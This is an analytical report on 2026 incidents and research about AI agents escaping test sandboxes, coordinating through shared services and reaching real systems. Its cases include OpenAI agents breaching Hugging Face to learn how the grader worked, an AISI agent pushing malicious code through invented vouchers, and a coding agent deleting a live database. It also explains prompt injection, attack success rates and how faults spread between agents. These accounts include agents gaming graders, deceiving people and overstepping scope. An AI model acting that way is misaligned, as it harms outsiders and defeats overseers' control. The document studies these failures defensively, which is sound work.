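A sandbox protects outsiders only if its barriers are where the operator thinks they are. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AISI all ran cybersecurity tests in which agents acted on real systems that had no part in the test. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the three companies' cases by the boundary each had relied on. The table below also includes AISI's tests.

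| Tests | What the operator intended | What was true | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents could reach neither the internet nor each other | All of them could write to one internal service, which could contact the internet | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, several dates | Agents had no internet access | A configuration error left the connection open | Agents got into real organisations' systems |
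| Google, May | Agents worked in a closed environment | An unintended route to the internet was open | An agent got into three organisations' systems, then stopped |
| AISI, July | Agents could use the internet but would attack only a simulated target | Agents could also open accounts and contact real people | An agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

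OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do. All the agents got the software packages they needed from the same copy of an internal service. That service was what Lampson called a storage channel, so the agents were not isolated from each other, even though each was nominally isolated from the network.

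The trouble started two months before the attack, during a training run rather than a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in that run on 12 May could not reach a protein data file that its task required, so it left a note in the package service asking for someone to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the public internet through the service, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

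OpenAI had two more warnings. On 27 June an alert led responders to the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could keep running. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package service offline, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

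The agents had a new board by the next day. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the new board, posting over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They shared discoveries, assigned tasks and adopted conventions such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other.

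On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet, and early the next day agents got into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators METR identified. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

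Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI revealed that agents were attacking the company's internal systems. While investigating the attack, responders found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored. On 20 July they connected the two incidents and began containment. OpenAI made its own public disclosure on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

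The stopping time T differed greatly between the two companies. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion within about three days of the first break-in, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. OpenAI took about eight weeks, counting from 26 May, to stop the wider activity. Staff had seen the message board twice, so detection was not really the weak point. They lacked a reason, or perhaps the authority, to treat it as an emergency.

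Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later added that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests. The agents did little damage given how much access they had, probably because they were looking for something specific. An agent with the same access but a different aim could have done far more damage.

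### What the agents were looking for

Published accounts differ on the agents' motive, meaning the purpose they gave in their written reasoning. OpenAI first described the agents as trying to find the answers to ExploitGym tasks and cheat, and it repeated that interpretation in its August technical report. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

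METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without doing the tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. But they expected the automatic grader to check the record of their work and reject any code obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could make their results look legitimate. OpenAI's grader did not check the record, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

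The two accounts lead to different precautions. If agents were looking for answers, an evaluator could store the answers where agents can't access them. If they were trying to learn how their work would be judged, that would help little, and any agent whose work is checked automatically could develop the same aim.

METR's account is better supported on this question because it draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. However, the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. The accounts also overlap, since the search for Hugging Face logins began as one agent's attempt to get a restricted dataset from a similar test.

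Both investigations agree that the agents did not aim to harm Hugging Face. The agents did recognise that the attack went beyond their task. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, quote an agent's reasoning from the lead-up to the attack. The agent noted that the action was out of scope and the task impossible, then added, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

### Open connections and false descriptions

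On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its agents in hacking exercises hosted on an outside firm's systems. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online, so the agents didn't have to break out. They treated real systems as part of the exercise and got into those of three organisations. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that in one case an agent published a malicious software package, which 15 machines installed.

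Falsely telling the agents that they were in a simulation probably made matters worse than telling them nothing. An agent told this can interpret any sign of a real company as part of the simulation, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. But the false description doesn't explain everything, since Lu and Bengio note that one older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped at the same point.

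Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. That total can't be used to calculate how often its agents misbehave, because a session could produce an incident only if the connection was open. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it found only when it examined sessions the first review had left out, as Raftari recounts.

Google's case resembles Anthropic's, though the public record consists of company statements and news reports. In May, during tests by the security firm Irregular, Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations, once with a guessed password and twice with publicly available logins it had found. Google said the model stopped each time, but by then it had already gained access.

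Between 25 and 28 July, AISI deliberately gave internet access to agents running Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested them with the developers' cybersecurity filters off. Lemieux and Abouzeid report 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in 12. In the most serious case, an agent found a public software project with a name similar to its simulated target. It submitted malicious code to the project, invented several people to vouch for the code, and kept pressing the maintainer after the harmful part was discovered. The last barrier was the judgement of the maintainer, who was not part of the test and refused the code.

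In September the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one with statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the case offline with a browser that held a saved sign-in. In 14 of 15 sessions, agents on five current models used the sign-in to enter the portal's restricted area, as though having access meant they had permission.

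### What researchers could rebuild

An incident happens once, under conditions outsiders can't inspect, so it is hard to know which condition caused it. Two groups tried to find out by setting up similar situations.

In September, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, split the OpenAI incident into four steps and built a small test environment for each. They ran several publicly available models 64 times per step. The steps were:

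1. writing stray files to the shared service while looking for a way onto the internet
2. asking other agents for help
3. sharing methods of attack with them
4. using a shared method to reach an outside system

The first task was ordinary office work. The agent had to fill in missing blood test results in a spreadsheet, using files it could not reach. One model, GLM 5.2, tried to get around the network block in all 64 runs and left files in the shared service in seven. It expressed concern in 47 runs that making up the missing data would be dishonest, but expressed reservations about hacking in only two.

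The fourth step, trying to reach outside systems, was very common. Asking other agents for help was rare and by far the hardest behaviour to reproduce. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the model had been trained to collaborate, made these requests much more common. This is consistent with OpenAI's disclosure that it had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents.

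Slocum and colleagues could not rebuild OpenAI's setting. They used simpler environments, which left agents fewer options and may have raised the rates. The "other agents" were scripts that left notes, and the researchers had to guess what to write in them. They had no access to the internal model, and safety filters stopped them from using the newest commercial models consistently. Hugging Face had encountered the same filters when it tried to analyse its own logs during the attack.

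In November, Wang and colleagues took a broader approach. From 253 reports of agent incidents, they built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each has a matched control that is identical except that it lacks the hazard blamed in the report. The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

In the Medicare case, agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 30 without it, giving an estimated τ of about 0.93. Across all the replications, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. These results are good evidence that the hazards can cause the harm, but weaker evidence about what happened in the original incidents, because the researchers had no access to company logs and filled the gaps in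 each report with neutral defaults.

A separate experiment, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), examined how coordination starts. Its agents could write to a shared store, but they were not told to collaborate or that others were using the store. They could still coordinate through it. To isolate the cause, the experiment included one control with no store and another in which each agent had a private one.

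This result seems to conflict with the difficulty Slocum and colleagues had in getting agents to ask for help. The likely explanation is that inventing a shared store is much harder than using one. In the September study, an agent had to think of using a package service to reach its peers, a step that agents can skip when they are given a store.

Behaviour that is rare in any one agent can become likely to appear somewhere when many agents are running. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would start a board, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N, which is 86% for 20,000 agents but 0.6% for 64 test runs. A developer could therefore test carefully, see nothing, and then encounter the behaviour in the first week of large-scale use. This calculation does not cover how quickly a message would then spread between agents.

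### Do these tests say anything about ordinary use?

There are good reasons to discount these incidents. The tasks asked the agents to attack software, the usual filters were off, and OpenAI let some agents work far longer than its products allow. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task, a huge budget and no approved way to give up will try strange things, and few businesses would deliberately set up an agent that way.

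OpenAI also repeated the test with the harness and system prompt from its products. In these preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The company has an interest in that result, and nobody independent has confirmed it. If the result holds, it is a large improvement, but a hundredth of 700 attackers is still seven. Seven might never have got as far as 700 did, because the agents relied on each other's discoveries, but a single agent started the board.

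Much of the behaviour appeared outside cybersecurity tests, which is the stronger reason for concern. The first message board grew out of a search for a protein file. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks had probed public data providers for weaknesses when normal retrieval failed. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 involved no attacker. In these cases, the agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

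Lu and Bengio describe a case from everyday use. An Australian asked his personal agent, which ran on a Claude model, whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved its user up to third. He told the agent to undo the change, but it could not restore the other person's place.

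Both the gym agent and the OpenAI agents found the approved route blocked and another one open, but the incidents differed in scale. A stranger lost a place in a class because of one agent and a weak booking system. The OpenAI incident involved hundreds of agents, which shared notes, had days to work and got into a company's production servers. It seems reasonable to expect incidents like the first in ordinary deployments now, but the 2026 tests don't provide a usable estimate of how often incidents like the second would occur.

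### Realism against exposure

Testing agents in a sealed environment protects outsiders, but it can't show what the agents would do to them. The agent in AISI's test used invented identities and pressured the maintainer, which required a real project and a real person. Without a connection, it might simply have failed its task, and AISI would have learned nothing about its willingness to deceive people.

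A second weakness of sealed tests is that models often notice that their surroundings are artificial. In the September replication, agents frequently wrote that they were probably in a test, and some guessed what it was measuring. An agent that believes it is in a test may behave better or more recklessly than it would in real use, and either way the evaluator learns little about how it would treat a customer.

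Open access gives evaluators more realistic evidence, but other people may have to pay for the repairs. If AISI's rate held, 1,000 runs under the same conditions would include about 82 with unsanctioned actions. A public body can argue that the knowledge is worth some risk, but the maintainer of a small software project had no chance to consider that argument.

Slocum and colleagues simulated the outside world, which looks like the obvious compromise. In the step about asking for help, some agents found a flaw in the commercial sandbox that hosted the test and used it to read the scoring code. They inferred that messaging other agents would earn a better score, so they did it. The researchers had to exclude those runs because the agents were now misbehaving in order to score well.

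Raftari mainly recommends that evaluators check that the boundary holds while the agent is running, and stop the test automatically if it fails. For Anthropic and Google, this would have been easy and probably sufficient, since a simple check from inside the sandbox would have shown that the internet was reachable. OpenAI already knew on 26 May that its boundary had failed, and needed a rule requiring someone to stop the runs. In AISI's tests, no boundary failed. Preventing the harm there would have meant limiting which people and sites the agents could contact, or having a person approve each message to a stranger, and either would have made the tests less realistic.

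## What changes when an agent is given tools, data and credentials?

An evaluator can keep an agent away from strangers, but a business often deploys an agent to deal with them. The refund agent would be useless if it couldn't read customers' messages and look up their orders. Each such connection can add risk in two ways. False or malicious content can mislead the agent through an input channel, where it receives text or data, and the agent's errors can do harm through an output channel, where it sends or changes something.

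If the retailer lets the refund agent read photographs that customers attach, the agent can misread them, so its failure rate r may rise, but a wrong refund still costs $80. If the retailer instead lets the agent send replacement goods worth $300, the agent may make no more mistakes than before, but some will cost more.

The two effects compound because text from any input can influence any output. An agent with three input channels open to outsiders and two output channels has six routes from an outsider's text to an outside effect. Adding one channel of each kind raises the total to 12. A security team that reviews tools one at a time can miss these routes, since each tool may be harmless on its own.

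Some channels also carry information in both directions. To fetch a web page, an agent sends a request to a server that someone else may control, and the address can contain private data. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that loading an image or showing the user a link to click can carry information out in the same way.

### How prompt injection works

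A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text. It follows instructions in that text, which is what makes it useful, but it can't reliably tell whose instructions they are. Prompt injection exploits this in five steps:

1. An attacker writes an instruction and puts it somewhere the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.
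2. A user gives the agent an ordinary task that leads it to this material.
3. The harness adds the material to the model's input.
4. The model treats the planted text as an instruction and outputs an action that serves the attacker.
5. The harness carries out the action with the agent's own permissions.

An attacker needs access only to something the agent reads, not to the organisation's systems. If the agent handles email, anyone who knows the address can send it something to read.

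Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a visitor as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command. Language models don't yet have an equally dependable separation. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model say something its vendor has forbidden. He worries that developers who confuse the two will ignore prompt injection, because they don't much mind if a model embarrasses its vendor.

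### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A version of the refund agent that sends its own replies has all three, even without a payment tool. It can look up customers' addresses, read messages from anyone and reply to the sender. An attacker could therefore send a message instructing it to include another customer's address in its reply.

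Stealing data this way requires every part of the chain to work:

P(theft) = P(planted text reaches the model) × P(the model follows it) × P(it can get the data) × P(it can send the data out)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. If the agent lacks any one of Willison's three properties, one factor is zero and so is the product. An agent with two of the properties may therefore look quite safe until someone adds a tool that supplies the third.

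For the refund agent, the private data is probably the easiest part to remove. The harness could look up only the orders of the customer who is writing, instead of letting the model search all orders. A hijacked reply could then reveal only what that customer was entitled to see.

One tool can supply the whole combination. Willison describes a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read public comments from strangers, open private projects and publish proposed changes containing data from those projects. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving agents tools. Vendors usually fix such flaws in their own products by closing the outgoing channel, but MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor controls which tools they combine.

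Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's versions of B and C are broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attackers who want to spend money or damage a system. The paying version of the refund agent would break the rule even if it never sent a reply. Meta gives three examples of how a developer might comply:

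| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer limits the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't open web addresses it has made up |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser has no saved logins, and the agent sees little private data |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | Filters on authorship keep out untrustworthy material |

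The rule depends heavily on what counts as removing a property. Human approval counts, but in Anthropic's study of approval prompts only 13.6% of testers blocked a clearly dangerous command, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule is also weak because it covers only one session at a time, and planted text can survive in the agent's memory. A later session with access to sensitive systems then complies with the rule only if the developer treats that memory as an untrustworthy input.

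### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish attack success rates for some models, and the best rates are low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Claude Opus 5 in July, gives the main figures for that model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and the Japanese site TechFeed report the rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's results from August, and VentureBeat covers the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

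| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed directly into the chat | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content the agent processes | 3.77% on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
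| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |

The tests differ too much to rank the two companies' models. Comparisons within one model are more useful and show how much the deployment matters. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most of the graphical tests when the attacker had 200 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 75 times as often when the instructions arrived in content as when they arrived through the chat, though the attacks may also have differed.

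Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist even repeated attempts. An organisation therefore needs to know how its agent's tasks compare with those in the test, because the average over 28 scenarios could be far below the rate for one of them.

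The 0% result for browsers is impressive, but it doesn't justify the word "solved". If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with seeing no failures. Results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public competition (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026). GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A low failure rate against human testers may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would fare against a better attacker.

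Even a low success rate can matter when strangers can message an agent for free. Suppose 20 of the refund agent's 2,000 daily messages contain an injection. At a success rate of 0.2%, one gets through about every 25 days. At 3.77%, about five get through each week. This is why Willison objects to products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote in June 2025, but the success rates in most of these tests are still above zero, so what the agent can reach after a successful attack still matters.

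Buyers may also struggle to find a relevant figure. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt injection rates for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate.

### Harm without an attacker

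The Rule of Two is a defence against prompt injection. Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and the deletion of PocketOS's database shows how serious those can be.

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, which developers use to try out changes. A credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request that deleted the volume, which held the live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed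 in Writing*.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. At that point he had only a three-month-old backup, and Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both sides later said the data had been restored.

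Nothing in Crane's account suggests that an outsider planted an instruction. The agent had access to a sensitive system (property B) and could change it (property C). Meta's internal coding agent has the same two properties and complies with the rule, but filtering its inputs by author would not have prevented this mistake. An attacker needs all three properties to hijack an agent and do serious damage, but B and C are enough for an accident.

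Crane also published an explanation in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this afterwards, when Crane asked for a reason, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. There is much stronger evidence for the deletion request itself, because Railway's account reproduces it.

Newer models may take such shortcuts rarely. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, in a few cases, to access a service illegitimately. It did so to complete the user's task. That rate could still mean up to 100 attempts per million outputs, and how much each one matters depends on which credentials the model can use.

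### Inherited authority

An agent usually acts with a person's credentials, so it can do whatever those credentials allow, whether or not the task needs it. It may run under an employee's account or find a token in a file, as one did at PocketOS. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He said nobody at the company knew it could also delete databases.

The system that receives an agent's request doesn't have any of this background. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which actions someone has authorised. Railway's software received a valid token and deleted the volume, just as it would have for one of PocketOS's own scripts.

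Employees also often have more access than they need, but they usually know what to leave alone. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account and notes that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the software treats them the same. An agent may not know this, and it can try many more commands in an hour than an employee would.

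Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was responsible for the excess access, and each has a reason to blame the other. Crane claims that every Railway token has full rights. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens and that this one had access to the whole account, though he concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. But the narrower tokens he describes limit access to a workspace, project or environment, rather than to an operation such as editing domains. If PocketOS needed to edit domains in production, a narrower token might still have been able to delete the production database.

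The agent also had Crane's authority without the protections that Railway had built for people. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, which protects customers even if they hand out tokens that grant too much access.

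An inventory of the agent's tools would probably not have revealed the danger. It would have listed a command line and access to the project's files, but the agent could delete the live database only because one of those files contained a credential that allowed it. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the deletion was among the agent's reachable capabilities. To find such capabilities, an organisation has to look for credentials in the files an agent can read and check what each one permits.

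### How connected agents are now

The best public evidence on agents' connections comes from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Merlin Stein, of AISI and the University of Oxford, collected MCP servers, which are packages of one or more tools, from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Removing duplicates and unrelated code left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

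A language model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time. About 51% of the published tools were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action.

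Downloads shifted towards action tools, which made up 27% of tool downloads at the start of the period and 65% at the end. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

The 65% figure is better evidence of what agents could do than of what they do. Stein had download data for only 3,854 servers, and a download records an installation, not a use. He also counted each installation of a server as one download of every tool in it. If one developer installs a browser controller with 20 action tools and another installs a single search tool, action tools account for 95% of the downloads, even if both developers only ever search. The data also leave out the ready-made connectors in commercial chatbots, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

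General-purpose tools, which give an agent a whole browser or computer rather than one function, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. In 94% of those downloads, the tools could also take actions. An employer can easily decide whether an agent should have a tool that only looks up orders, but a browser is much harder to judge because it lets the agent do almost anything its signed-in user can do on the web. Anthropic lists opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files among the actions an attacker could exploit in a browser agent.

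Most of this activity is still in software development, which accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools that move money are a small part of the total but have spread quickly. Stein found that the number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

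## How do failures spread between connected agents?

Unlike a payment tool, which only carries out a request, an agent can act on a message, add to it and pass it on. One agent's mistake can therefore become another agent's input. In the loss formula, k is the number of processes that share a fault, and it grows until someone stops the spread.

Suppose the retailer splits the refund work among several agents. One summarises the customer's message, another checks the policy and a third makes the payment. At least four kinds of fault can pass between them:

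- a false fact, such as a summary stating that the parcel never arrived when the customer had reported a broken kettle
- a harmful instruction, such as text that a fraudster put in the message and the first agent copied into its summary
- a bad plan, such as skipping the order lookup because the database is slow
- a faulty tool, such as a script that one agent writes to calculate refunds and that counts the delivery charge twice

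The faulty script may be the hardest to notice. No message between the agents looks wrong, but every agent that uses the script pays too much.

### Why a message can get too much authority

A model receives another agent's message in the same sequence of text as its own instructions, a weakness that prompt injection exploits. The message may also leave out the evidence for its claims. If an agent tells a payment agent only that a customer is entitled to a refund, the payment agent can't see that the customer was the only source for this claim.

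Agents seem more likely to take a harmful action when it continues unfinished work. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. On normal tasks, agents in four model set-ups did so 0–5% of the time. When the researchers inserted half-finished unsafe work into the agent's history and told it to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked for the same harmful action directly. An agent that would refuse a harmful request may therefore still carry it out if it looks like work already under way. A message from another agent might influence an agent less than its own history does, so these rates may overstate how often unsafe work would continue from one agent to another.

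The wording of a false claim also affects how often it corrupts a group's work. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put false claims into groups of agents built with six popular software frameworks. In all but one combination of framework and task, a plainly stated claim corrupted the final result in at most about 12% of runs. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy, the rate was 85–100% in five of the frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth.

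### The threshold for spread

Suppose one agent has a fault. It contacts m other agents, and each of them accepts the fault with probability p and then contacts m more. On average, each affected agent passes the fault to R others:

R = m × p

Those R agents each pass it to R more, which makes R² agents in the next round, R³ in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink. Adding them up gives the average number of affected agents, including the first:

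1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With p = 0.2 and four contacts per agent, R is 0.8 and one fault affects five agents on average. If each of the five handles as many refunds as the paying version and the fault spreads quickly, the average loss is about the same as in the shared version. With six contacts, R is 1.2 and the expected total of affected agents has no limit. The tenth round would add about six agents on average and the thirtieth about 237, so the fault could spread through the whole system. The threshold is 1/p contacts, which is five here.

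Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Even with six contacts, about 63% of faults die out without intervention because the first few agents happen to reject them. A company could see several faults disappear this way and wrongly conclude that its network is safe. Just below the threshold, small changes have large effects. With four contacts, raising p from 0.2 to 0.24 increases R to 0.96 and the average number of affected agents from five to 25.

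The calculation assumes that all agents have the same m and p, that they accept or reject the fault independently, and that no contact has encountered the fault before. It also assumes that each affected agent passes the fault on only once, that nobody corrects it, and that the system is large enough for the fault to keep reaching new agents.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) derives a threshold that needs fewer of these assumptions. In its model, an agent can reject a false claim before passing it on, which lowers p, or correct it later, which gives the claim less time to spread. The threshold replaces m with the network's spectral radius, a number calculated from the table of which agents can message which others. If links run both ways and every agent has the same number of contacts, the spectral radius equals m.

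Niu and colleagues also show that adding contacts doesn't always raise R. If an agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, having more contacts makes each link weaker, and R stays the same. The simple formula fits a group chat better, because one message reaches everyone in full.

Operators may also undercount m. Wu and colleagues examined public set-ups for testing agents and found one in which two separate test environments shared a network by default. The researchers passed data from one environment to the other. OpenAI's agents had used an unplanned channel of this kind for their message board before the Hugging Face attack. In another case Wu and colleagues cite, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, some containing answers to tasks.

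### Hubs, loops and short chains

The average number of contacts is a poor guide to how far a fault spreads in a network with a hub, which is an agent that many others communicate through. Suppose one coordinating agent exchanges messages with 25 workers, which have no other contacts, and p is 0.2. A fault that starts in the coordinator affects six agents on average, and one that starts in a worker affects 2.2. The formula predicts only 1.6, because the average agent has 1.9 contacts, which gives an R of 0.38.

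Xie and colleagues measured a larger difference in two frameworks with this structure. An error they planted in the coordinator reached every agent, but when they planted it in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Loops can slow the spread of a fault by sending messages back to agents that already have it, since those messages reach no new agents. But an agent that rejected a claim may also hear it again from others, which gives it more chances to accept. If it accepts with probability 0.2 each time, three independent exposures raise its chance of accepting to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A loop can also return a fault to an agent that had corrected it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes a similar loop in infrastructure, where a power cut causes an internet outage that then causes further power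 cuts.

Whether a fault survives in a loop of agents depends on how fast they drop it. Xie and colleagues fitted a model to records of their attacks. They estimated that, at each step, an agent adopted the false claim from an affected neighbour with a probability of 0.22 to 0.99, depending on the framework, and dropped it with a probability of at most 0.02. At those rates, a false claim that enters a loop is likely to stay there.

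A fault can spread through an entire short chain even when R, the average number of agents to which each faulty agent passes it, is below 1. In one framework, four agents worked in sequence and p, the probability that a fault passes from one agent to another, was about 0.985. If each agent passes the fault only to the next one, R is also 0.985. In a long enough chain, a fault would then reach 67 agents on average, so almost every fault would reach the end of a chain of four.

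### Experiments on groups of agents

In several 2026 experiments, researchers introduced a fault into a group of agents and followed its spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave groups wrong information while they answered questions that required several documents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to spread beliefs among agents that shared a coding project. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests an attack that plants a new goal, which then spreads as agents exchange files and other work.

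| Experiment | Agents | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | 6 copies of grok-4.3 | 2, 4 or 5 contacts each | On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 contacts accepted the first agent's false answer |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 or 4, in six frameworks | Chain, star or everyone connected | An outdated notice reached every agent in five frameworks and 89% in the sixth |
| Yu and colleagues | Groups using one of three Qwen models | Six workflows, including voting and debate | Accuracy fell by about 2–4 points when one agent got the error, and by 16–27 when all did |
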